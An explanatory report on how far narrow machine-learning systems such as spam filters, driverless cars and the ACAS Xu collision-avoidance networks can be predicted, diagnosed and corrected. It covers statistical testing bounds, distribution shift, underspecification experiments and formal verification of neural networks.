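# How predictable narrow learned systems are, and whether their failures can be diagnosed and corrected

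## What it means for a narrow learned system to be predictable, diagnosable and correctable

A narrow learned system is a computer system whose behaviour on one task, or a small set of tasks, comes at least partly from training on data or experience. Examples include programs that play Go, filter spam, warn a hospital ward that a patient may be developing sepsis, or detect pedestrians for a driverless car. General-purpose systems such as ChatGPT are not narrow; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines them by the variety of tasks they can perform. Narrow systems are much older. In 1959, Arthur Samuel described a checkers program that used learning methods. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, that description contained the first printed use of the phrase "machine learning".

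A narrow learned system can be predictable, diagnosable or correctable without being all three. It is predictable if someone can tell, before it goes into use, what it will do. It is diagnosable if someone can find what in the data, the model or the surrounding system causes a failure, well enough to say when the failure will recur. It is correctable if a change can remove a whole class of failure, not just the instance somebody noticed, without adding comparable failures elsewhere. A common view combines all three claims, holding that such systems behave predictably and that engineers can find and repair their faults much as they do in ordinary software.

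### Scope, behaviour and results

In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AI that outperforms people across the board, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) distinguishes a system's scope (the domains over which it applies), its behaviour (the sorts of things it does) and its results (its actual outputs). Conventional software generally has the scope and behaviour its designers intended, although its results may surprise them, and Aguirre holds that the same is true of narrow AI. His example is a top-tier chess program. Its scope is chess, and its behaviour is to make chess moves and generally nothing else. Its results are the particular moves, which no human can reliably predict, since anyone who could would already play at least as well as the program.

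The claim is partly a definition. Aguirre calls it "really just another way to define narrow AI", and on that reading a system that behaved unpredictably would not be narrow, so no evidence could count against the claim. To test it, one has to identify narrow systems by how engineers made them and then ask whether those systems are predictable. Aguirre also describes narrow AI this way, as deliberately trained for a particular task or small set of tasks. The summary of the same essay describes AI systems that learn as "inherently unpredictable" and makes no exception for narrow ones.

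In the chess example, people accept that the moves are unpredictable because they can foresee that the program will probably win. A car that brakes hard for a shadow stays within its scope, which is driving, and braking is a normal part of its behaviour, but the result is wrong and the driver behind may run into it. Someone can therefore accept Aguirre's claim that a system's scope and behaviour are predictable and still know nothing about how often, or where, it will fail.

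In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint on police use of AI that has not yet passed peer review, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that developers can calculate a narrow model's error rate and identify the cases it gets wrong. Developers can do this because the model takes defined inputs and returns a defined output, such as a risk score or a match probability, and they decide beforehand what a correct output is. Relins and Birks concede that a narrow system may be wrong in ways that were hard to anticipate, and that the record of such systems in criminal justice rules out any guarantee of safety. Their argument therefore supports the claim that people can measure a narrow system's failures, but not the much stronger claim that they can foresee each one.

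Others consider narrow systems brittle. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, the engineer Mary Cummings (2021) calls an algorithm brittle if it cannot generalise or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. For example, a vision system that worked the day before can fail to recognise a lane marking partly covered by snow, or a traffic sign with a branch hanging over it, though any driver would recognise both. The usual remedy is to collect more examples of the condition that caused the failure and retrain the system. Cummings doubts that this "finger-in-the-dyke engineering" is practical, because every new sensor, and every new set of conditions a sensor meets, requires another large dataset. Brooks states the same worry as a law: unless somebody tightly limits where and how a system operates, which he calls putting it in a box,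 rare cases will keep turning up, and engineers will need decades to find and fix them all. He adds that the fixes are themselves "AI-complete", meaning roughly that each would require a more capable system than the one being fixed.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly talking about different worlds. Brooks calls chess a closed world, with no surprises about which pieces can be on the board, and a road an open one, where tumbleweed and sheets of styrofoam turn up. Aguirre's example comes from the closed world and Cummings's from the open one. Driving is narrow in the sense that it is a single task, but that doesn't limit what may appear in front of the car. Brooks's law also makes an exception for systems that are boxed in, which is more or less the condition under which Aguirre's claim is most plausible.

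Pessimists' forecasts of timing also need checking. In his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), Brooks records that Waymo, Google's driverless-taxi company, had a service in San Francisco that looked like the one he had forecast for 2032 at the earliest, and that it arrived about eight years before that date. But he notes that remote staff still help the cars out of situations they cannot handle.

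### How a trained model differs from a written program

A programmer who writes a spam filter by hand specifies its rules, such as which addresses to block. If the filter blocks the wrong message, someone can trace the error to the rule that caused it. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes how developers of a task-specific model instead assemble inputs with their "ground truth" answers and build a system that reproduces those answers, hoping it will also be right about new inputs. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers inside the model that determine what it does. The basic unit of a neural network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and an adjustable threshold, and passes the sum through a function that squeezes it into a fixed range. Large networks contain millions or billions of these units. The training procedure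 adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the model's score on the examples, and no person decides what any single weight should be.

People call such models opaque because nobody can read the reasons for an output off the weights. Even so, a trained model with fixed weights and no built-in randomness will repeat its mistakes reliably. *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026) lists this kind of reproducibility among the advantages of traditional software, where a defect can usually be reproduced even if it is expensive to fix. But the model's mistakes can't be traced to a line of code that somebody wrote for a purpose and can now see is wrong. Ordinary software is also a modest standard. Cummings remarks in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that code is "incredibly error-prone" and gets worse as systems grow more complex.

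Engineers cannot read the rules a model has learned, so they test it instead. In a held-out test, they set aside some of the collected examples, train the model on the rest, and count its errors on the examples they set aside. Both sets come from the same source, so the error rate is a fair estimate of how often the model will err on further cases from that source. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues for narrow systems on this basis: as long as new inputs come from the same source as the training examples, engineers can describe a well-tuned system's behaviour statistically, audit it and certify it.

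Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model trained on and the cases it meets in use, and it can be small. Cummings imagines a fleet of driverless cars that moves from a city with one kind of bus to a city with others, where what the model learned about where a bus begins and ends no longer applies. The held-out error rate from the first city may then be a poor guide to how the model will perform in the second.

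A model can also do well on a test by relying on a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to carry over to harder conditions, such as those of the real world. For example, a model that learned to recognise cows from photographs taken in pastures may be relying on the grass, which goes with the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. A held-out test will not reveal this, because its cows are in pastures too. One training procedure can also produce several models that score equally well on the test but behave differently elsewhere, which is called underspecification.

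The failures described so far are accidental, but someone can also choose an input to make the model fail, which is called an adversarial input. Cummings cites an experiment in which four black and white stickers on a stop sign led a vision algorithm to classify it as a 45-miles-per-hour speed limit sign. Such results concern worst-case performance, which is how badly a system can do on the least favourable inputs. The held-out test measures average-case performance, which is how well it does on typical inputs. A system with excellent average performance can still do very badly in the worst case, and whether that matters depends on whether anyone or anything is likely to search for the inputs that make it fail.

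### A spam filter with three weights

An invented spam filter, simple enough to work through by hand, shows how predicting, diagnosing and correcting a failure differ. The filter scores each message by adding 2.5 if the text contains the word "free", adding 1 if it contains "invoice", and subtracting 0.5 if the user knows the sender. These weights were set in training. The filter flags a message as spam when the score exceeds 1.5. A friend writes to say that she is free on Thursday. Her message scores 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0, so the filter wrongly flags it.

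An engineer could repair this by lowering the weight of "free" to 1.5 or by changing the weight of a known sender from −0.5 to −1. The table shows the outcome for every kind of message that contains "free". Messages without the word never score above 1 and pass with the original weights and with either repair.

| Words in the message | Sender | Original weights | "Free" lowered to 1.5 | Known sender changed to −1 |
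|---|---|---|---|---|
| "free" | unknown | 2.5, flagged | 1.5, passes | 2.5, flagged |
| "free" | known | 2.0, flagged | 1.0, passes | 1.5, passes |
| "free" and "invoice" | unknown | 3.5, flagged | 2.5, flagged | 3.5, flagged |
| "free" and "invoice" | known | 3.0, flagged | 2.0, flagged | 2.5, flagged |

One can predict the filter's verdict on every message, because three yes-or-no features allow only eight kinds of message and one can list them all. The list shows that the original filter flags exactly those messages that contain "free" and that the other two features never change the verdict, which a glance at the weights would not reveal. Listing every case soon becomes impractical, since thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion combinations and a photograph has far more than thirty features. Engineers must therefore test models of realistic size on a sample of inputs, as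 in the held-out test. If few of the sampled messages from friends contain "free", the error rate will hardly reflect the fact that the filter wrongly flags such messages.

The failure is also easy to diagnose. The word "free" contributes 2.5 and a known sender takes off only 0.5, which is never enough to bring the total down to the threshold. This counts as a diagnosis because we can use it to predict that the failure will recur whenever a known sender uses the word. The filter may have learned "free" as a shortcut because it went with spam in the training messages, but checking this would require the training data. In a large network, no single weight corresponds to "free". Relins and Birks point to techniques that systematically vary the inputs to find which of them most influenced a prediction. An influential feature is a clue to the cause, but a full diagnosis must also correctly predict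 the next failure.

Correction is harder, even in this toy example. With "free" at 1.5 the friend's message passes, but so does spam from a stranger that contains only "free", since its score of 1.5 does not exceed the threshold. The filter now flags a message only if it contains both words, because a weight applies to every message the filter scores, not only to the one that prompted the complaint. The other repair looks better, as it changes a single row of the table, but whether it fully corrects the filter depends on the mail. If criminals often take over people's accounts and send spam to their contacts, those messages have the same features as the friend's and get the same score. No choice of weights can tell them apart, so the filter would need a new feature. A friend's message that mentions a free invoice template also still goes to the spam folder.

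In practice, an engineer would more likely add the friend's message to the training examples and train again, which may change all three weights. Software engineers have a maxim for this, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) extends it from the data to the settings of the training procedure, such as the number of layers in a network. When one model's output is another's input, a small improvement in the first model can make the second worse.

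### Learned parts and hand-written parts

Training set the spam filter's weights, but a person may well have chosen the threshold, the list of features and what happens to a flagged message. Many deployed systems combine learned parts with parts that people chose. According to *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax*, the predictive model is often a single component in a larger workflow of fixed rules. *Machine Learning Systems for Intelligent Services in the IoT* (2020), a survey, reports an analysis by Sculley and colleagues in which the learning code is only a small part of a system that also includes data collection, configuration and monitoring.

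Engineers must therefore trace a failure of the whole system to one of its parts before they can repair it. Cummings describes a car that first uses a learned model to classify an object in its path as an animal, and then applies a rule that the car should stop for animals. If the car fails to stop, either the model missed the animal or the rule did not cover the case. Fixing the model requires new data and retraining, with the side effects that the spam filter illustrates, while fixing the rule requires editing something a person can read. Some failures are harder to trace to one part because each part does what its makers intended but the combination fails, as can happen when a written rule discards the model's less confident detections. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) uses the term entanglement for components so interwoven that modifying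 one requires changing others.

An incident in Brooks's scorecard shows how easily an observer could blame the wrong part of a system. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, stationary Waymo cars blocked intersections where the traffic lights had gone dark. According to Waymo, its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally requests a confirmation check, which Brooks takes to mean that a remote employee looks at the camera images and tells the car what to do. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. On this account, the failure lay in the confirmation protocol, which Waymo had adopted out of caution during its early deployment, and in the number of people available to answer, although it looked as if the cars could not interpret a dark traffic light. Waymo set about changing the protocol.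 Its explanation is a company's account of its own failure, and it does not settle whether a written rule or a learned estimate of confidence triggers the requests.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical proofs, controlled experiments and games each provide a different kind of evidence about the three claims. A proof can cover every input, including the worst case, but only under its assumptions. If it assumes that the data in training and in use come from the same source, it doesn't apply to a new city with new buses. In a controlled experiment, researchers can plant a shortcut, or change one thing about the data and hold the rest fixed. They then know the cause of a failure and can check whether a diagnostic method finds it, but the planted fault may be simpler than those that arise unplanned. Games such as Go have fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so they are well suited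 to searching for a system's worst case and testing whether a repair survives a renewed attack, although they leave out the unexpected situations that arise in an open world.

Studies of deployed systems show how often failures occur among real patients or customers, but usually cannot isolate the causes. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, argues that real-world testing is essential for uncovering latent failure modes and that relying only on simulation could lead to catastrophic oversights. Accident investigations can trace a single failure through sensors, model, written rules and human supervisors in more detail than any other source. Because they begin from a crash, they cannot by themselves show how many similar journeys ended without one.

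## Theory: what can be guaranteed before a system is used

An engineer can list every output of a spam filter with three yes-or-no features. This is impractical for a model of realistic size, so the engineer can either test a sample of inputs and reason statistically about the rest, or prove that the model behaves in a certain way on every input in some region. Both methods give guarantees, but statistical guarantees require the inputs in use to resemble those tested, and proofs require that someone can write down what the model should do.

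### What a held-out test guarantees

Suppose a model gets 100 of 10,000 held-out cases wrong, a measured error of 1%. Its true error is the share it would get wrong over an unlimited supply of cases from the same source, which nobody can observe directly. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far the two are likely to differ. If the n test cases are independent of one another, the probability that the measured error misses the true error by ε or more is at most

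2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting this to 0.05 and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With n = 10,000, ε is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 0.014. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured 1%. Here "95% confidence" means that a range calculated this way misses the true error for at most one test set in twenty. Halving the margin takes four times as many test cases.

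The formula does not include the weights, so the bound holds for a network with a billion weights as well as for a filter with three, whether or not anyone understands the model. This is the best argument for calling narrow systems predictable, and it is a good one within its limits.

The bound holds only if the test cases are independent. Ten thousand frames from one hour of video are not 10,000 independent cases, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If engineers try 100 models on the same test and keep the best one, its score may be partly luck, so they need a wider margin that covers all 100 models at once, which is about 2.0 points. The bound also applies only to the average error. A pedestrian detector with a true error rate of 1% may miss pedestrians more or less at random, or it may miss every pedestrian in a wheelchair, if they make up 1% of the pedestrians in the data.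 The error rate is the same in both cases, so an engineer can use the bound to predict how many failures to expect, but not which cases will fail.

### Cases the test left out

Hoeffding's inequality applies only while cases keep coming from the same source. Suppose that in use 5% of cases are of a kind that the test never included, and that the error on the other 95% is exactly 1%. If e is the error on the new kind, then

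total error = 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × e.

The test does not constrain e. The total error is 0.95% if the model gets all the new cases right and 5.95% if it gets them all wrong. More tests on familiar cases would estimate the 1% more precisely but would not narrow this five-point gap.

Closing the gap requires either an assumption about how the new cases relate to the old ones or some data on the new cases, and a small sample can be enough. By the same inequality, 100 test cases of the new kind would fix e to within about 14 points. Since e counts for only a twentieth of the total, the total would then be uncertain by about 0.7 points either way. An engineer who knows what is missing can often deal with it quickly. The operator in Cummings's example, whose cars move to a city with unfamiliar buses, could photograph the buses first, but only if someone realized that buses might matter. Experiments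 are needed to find out how large e is in practice.

### Why testing cannot easily rule out rare failures

A margin of 1.4 points is too wide to be useful for failures much rarer than one in a hundred. In the United States in 2013, road crashes killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their death rate is no higher.

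Let F be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, here 0.0000000109, and let R = 1 − F be the chance of getting through a mile without one. The chance of n such miles in a row is Rⁿ. To reach confidence C, the testers need n to be large enough that a car with failure rate F would complete the run with probability of only 1 − C. Hence Rⁿ = 1 − C, and

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

With C = 0.95, the numerator is −3.00, and ln(R) is very nearly −F, so n is about 3.00 / 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. This is the most favourable case, in which nobody dies. If the cars have fatal crashes at about the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same fleet.

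When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a fatal crash. A car ten times as deadly as the average human driver would have had about an 87% chance of doing the same. More frequent failures, such as injuries, are easier to measure. Police and insurers record about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that a car does no worse than human drivers. For deaths, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) says that it may be impossible to gauge safety accurately before a great many of the cars are in use.

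The calculation also assumes that F stays the same for all 275 million miles. A software update breaks that assumption because the updated car is a different system with its own failure rate. If engineers retrain the pedestrian detector, the earlier miles are evidence about the new version only to the extent that somebody can show that retraining did not make fatal errors more likely, and testing that directly would take another 275 million miles. A company that updated its software every month and repeated the full test each time would need about 15,000 cars driving day and night. In practice, developers rely on engineering judgement, rather than the formula, to carry over some confidence from one version to the next, which is reasonable if the change is small and well understood.

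### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification uses a proof instead of a sample. It works best on networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum x and outputs max(0, x), so a positive sum passes unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. The graph of this function consists of two straight pieces, which makes the whole network piecewise linear. Within any region of inputs where each unit stays on one of its pieces, the network's output is a linear function of the inputs.

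An invented braking controller shows the procedure. Its input is the distance d in metres to an obstacle. Its two units compute u = max(0, 6 − d) and v = max(0, 4 − d), and its output is u − 2v. The car brakes if the output is at least 1.

The engineer first states a property as a region of inputs and a set of allowed outputs, for example that at every distance from 3 to 5 metres the output is at least 1. A program called a solver then searches for a violation, meaning an input in the region whose output is not allowed. Throughout this region 6 − d is positive, so u equals 6 − d. The other unit, v, may be on either piece, so the solver splits the region at 4 metres. From 3 to 4 metres v equals 4 − d, and the output is (6 − d) − 2(4 − d) = d − 2. From 4 to 5 metres v is zero, and the output is 6 − d. In both halves the output lies between 1 and 2, so there is no violation and the property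 holds at every one of the infinitely many distances in the region.

If the engineer extends the region to cover 0 to 5 metres, the formula d − 2 applies down to zero and falls below 1 when the obstacle is closer than 3 metres. The solver then returns a counterexample, such as a distance of 1 metre, where the output is −1 and the car does not brake. Anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input.

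Each unit whose piece is in doubt can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could in principle require 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. This means that a proposed violation is quick to check, but a method that could quickly find or rule out one in every network would also quickly solve a large family of hard problems. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

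The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each of several variables so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", is true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is, and it needs only one ReLU. A network can compute this for every clause and add up the results, with some further units to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. Its output can reach the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution, so determining whether the output can reach that number also determines whether the puzzle can be solved.

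The theorem concerns the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier. The Reluplex solver extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints. The simplex method starts with values that break some of the constraints and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex also lets the value after a ReLU temporarily disagree with the value before it, and repairs that mismatch in the same way. It splits the problem only when the same unit has needed five repairs. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about a tenth of the units, the narrowed ranges made further splits unnecessary.

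### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

Katz and colleagues tried the solver on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They then replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that take up less than three megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. The five inputs are the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out faults between the points tested.

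The solver proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. It also proved that one network always advises "strong right" when an intruder is close by and approaching from the left. It ran out of time on some properties. Another property required a network to either advise "clear of conflict" or repeat its previous advice to turn weakly left, and the solver found an input for which the network did neither. This confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that had already shown up in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

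One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is far away and much slower. It failed on 35 networks, and the engineers then decided that the networks were acceptable and the property was too strict. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so if they last advised a turn, they may keep advising one.

### How far verifiers reach today

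Researchers compare their solvers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Eleven teams entered in 2026, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the field has improved on its original test case, ACAS Xu. In 2017, checking a single ACAS Xu property took about 110 hours of computing across 41 networks and timed out on four more. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 of the competition's ACAS Xu problems, proving 139 and refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The table compares that result with three others.

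| What the network is for | Inputs | Adjustable numbers in the network | Problems settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for unmanned aircraft | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Certifying that a controller stays safe | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts | 400 to 800 | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Sorting small photographs into 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |

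The table somewhat exaggerates the effect of size, because the competing team that proposed the photograph problems had removed those that a simpler method could already prove. Even so, the networks in the last row are small by current standards, and the property is modest. It holds if one chosen photograph keeps its classification when every colour value changes by a tiny amount, so proofs for 160 photographs do not cover any others.

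Networks can also lose accuracy when developers train them to be easy to verify. Another benchmark in the competition uses classifiers trained in this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One classifier got 57% of unaltered test photographs right, while ordinary classifiers get well over 90%. For 35% of the test photographs, a verifier could certify that the classifier's answer was correct and would stay the same under changes of up to 8 steps on the 255-step colour scale. That share was measured on 10,000 held-out photographs and can be expected to hold for future photographs only if they come from the same source, so Hoeffding's condition applies here too.

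A proof can also be wrong because of errors in the program that produced it. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors were not a guarantee. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, while an unfinished new tool with a late bug gave 955. Running the network on an alleged counterexample easily shows whether it is real, but a false proof is harder to catch. Ladner and colleagues have a longer-term goal of requiring solvers to produce proofs that others can check.

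Aviation regulators are still working out what evidence to accept. In November 2025 the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal is meant to prepare the industry for systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that collaborate with them (Level 2), and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would fit the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA had already published a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Its approach, "learning assurance", adapts the usual development process for aircraft software by adding steps for managing data and for training and checking the model. But EASA has said that several areas need further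 research to identify "efficient and practicable means of compliance", so it has stated some of its objectives before anyone has a workable way to show that a system meets them.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only a property that someone could write down. The first proof about the braking controller was correct, but it did not show that the car would drive into an obstacle 1 metre away. Likewise, the ACAS Xu proofs establish only that the networks give certain advice in certain situations. Whether following that advice prevents collisions depends on how both aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left that question for later work.

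The difficulty is greater for cameras, because proving that a detector never misses a pedestrian would require defining the region of pixel values that contains all pictures of pedestrians. An engineer who could define that region would have little need to train a detector. The properties for photographs therefore concern tiny changes to chosen examples. One benchmark in the 2026 competition tries to avoid this problem with a network trained to generate pictures of a vehicle ahead from five numbers (the distance and four values that vary the surroundings). The benchmark joins this generator to a network that estimates the distance, so solvers can check the estimate over whole ranges of distances and surroundings. The two best tools settled 20 of the 21 problems. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it excludes snow if the generator never learned to draw it.

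Verification is more useful for the many narrow systems that do not take images as input. The inputs to ACAS Xu are a handful of physical quantities with known ranges, and engineers can use those quantities to specify what the system should do. The same is true of many controllers. The safety certificates in the second row of the table must hold at every point of a bounded region that represents all the states the system may be in, so a proof covers every state in that region. The proof still assumes that the sensor readings and the model of the system's motion are correct. If a faulty sensor reported the wrong distance, the system would give correct advice for the wrong situation. Engineers can test sensors separately, however, and a proof is often enough for a component of this kind.

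Proofs are also easier to redo after an update. Retraining a network invalidates the proofs about it, just as it undermines the evidence from earlier miles. But engineers can rerun all 186 ACAS Xu checks in six hours at most, and if retraining has broken one of those properties, the solver will return an input that violates it.

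## Experiments on predicting behaviour outside the training data

If 5% of the cases in use are of a kind missing from the held-out test, the test does not measure the error on that 5%. Experimenters can measure it by altering the test cases or by collecting new ones from another hospital, year or camera. Their results seem to conflict. In some experiments, models with the same held-out score behave very differently on new data, while in others, accuracy on new data is so close to a linear function of accuracy on old data that it can be predicted from the old score.

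### Equal scores, different models

A training pipeline is everything that turns data into a finished model, including the network's design and the procedure that adjusts its weights. Most pipelines make some choices at random, such as the network's starting weights, and a number called the seed determines those choices. Engineers have no reason to prefer one seed to another, but D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) asked whether the seed matters in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

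A model's risk is its average loss on cases from a given distribution, where the loss measures how wrong each prediction is. Under their definition, a pipeline is underspecified if, among the models it chooses from, it could return many different ones whose risk is close to the lowest achievable on the distribution that supplies both the training data and the held-out test. These models may have very different risks on another distribution.

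Even when a model has exactly the right form, different versions of it can fit the training data equally well and make different predictions outside it. Epidemic forecasting is an example. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others and D the number of days for which a person stays infectious. While nearly everybody is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D per day, so early case counts determine only that difference. If it is 0.2, then β could be 0.3 with D at 10 days, or 0.7 with D at 2 days, and both pairs fit the early data equally well. But in the standard equations, the first pair gives a peak with 30% of the population infected at once, and the second a peak of about 4.5%. D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early data and found that the arbitrary starting value of D determined the forecast.

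Nobody can write down F* for a large network, so they sampled it by retraining the same pipeline several times with small changes, usually only to the seed, and checking that the held-out scores were nearly equal. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a requirement that the held-out test does not cover.

The vision experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It also used 30 copies of BiT, a bigger network first trained on a much larger collection. The BiT copies differed in the seed and in how the last stage of training began. The stress tests were ImageNet photographs with heavy artificial damage, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in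 brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The scores of the ResNet-50 copies differ more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. The held-out scores were not useful for predicting which copy would do best on pixelated images, because they were almost identical. The table also shows that the seed mattered less than pixelation, which lowered every copy's score by about 56 points, far more than the copies differed from one another.

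The medical imaging experiments were smaller. D'Amour and colleagues made ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, differing only in the random starting weights for the final stage of training, and tested them on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more on these images than on the ordinary test, and chance was an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a model for skin conditions varied more on some skin types than overall. The variation was larger than chance would readily explain for type IV on a six-point scale (p = 0.03), but not for type II, and the researchers call the skin results exploratory.

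For clinical risk prediction, the researchers used a model that warns of acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, trained on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They built 15 versions, using five random seeds and three designs of the network's basic unit. On a measure that combines the share of injuries caught with the share of alarms that were right, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100. As a stress test, the researchers shifted the time of day in each record and removed blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis. These changes should barely affect a model that relies on the state of the kidneys, but strongly affect one that relies on hospital routine, such as the habit of ordering extra tests for worrying patients. Under the stress test, scores fell and varied more between versions. The test is imperfect, since kidney function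 does vary over the day and the removed blood tests do contain some information about the patient, but neither fact explains why versions that differed only in their seed were affected so differently.

Linear models can have the same problem as neural networks, even though anyone can read their weights. The same team built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure in the eye from genetic data. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so each model used one variant from every such cluster, and the choice of variants differed between models. The models did about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study, but their performance varied much more on participants from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the models' scores on the two groups was only 0.135. Reading every weight would not show which models would transfer, because the training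 data did not determine which variant in a cluster mattered.

### Adding what the data leave out

Underspecification is easier to fix than some other failures. D'Amour and colleagues contrast it with a skin-cancer model that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they suspected were cancerous. The ink carried information about the diagnosis, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse on the held-out test. When a pipeline is underspecified, a better-behaved model with an equally good score may already be in F*, and engineers then only need a way to select it. In a preliminary check on the kidney model, removing the time stamps from the training data did not lower the held-out score.

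In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) define the degree of underspecification as the volume of a subset of weight settings divided by the volume of all the settings that a network design allows. The subset is the largest in which every model has low error on both the training and the validation data, but any two models disagree on nearly all cases from the new distribution. No score on the old distribution can rank these models, so Teney and colleagues conclude that engineers need to add an assumption to choose which one to use on new data. They also expose the ambiguity by training several models at once, with a penalty if two of them respond to the same features of the input. On questions about pictures, this produced models that mostly gave the same answers while relying on different parts of the image.

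In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years later. Other things being equal, a later stage of cancer should never improve the forecast. But a neural network and a model made of many small decision trees both predicted better survival at some later stages, and the relation between stage and survival had a different shape in each model. To supply the missing requirements, Vallon and colleagues asked clinicians which features should only ever raise or only ever lower the chance of survival, and built the answers into the tree model's training as constraints. The constrained model performed as well as the original.

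The result supports the idea that a pipeline can satisfy further requirements without losing accuracy. The method is limited, however, because its constraints cover only relations that a clinician thought to name. In a randomised experiment, Vallon and colleagues then showed clinicians how the constrained and unconstrained models arrived at their predictions for individual patients. Clinicians noticed the difference more readily the more the two models differed, so such a review is most likely to miss the subtler faults.

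### Accuracy on the line

Performance on new data can still be predictable. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained or collected more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on a test from a new distribution against its accuracy on a held-out test from the old one. For many pairs of distributions, the points lay almost exactly on a line.

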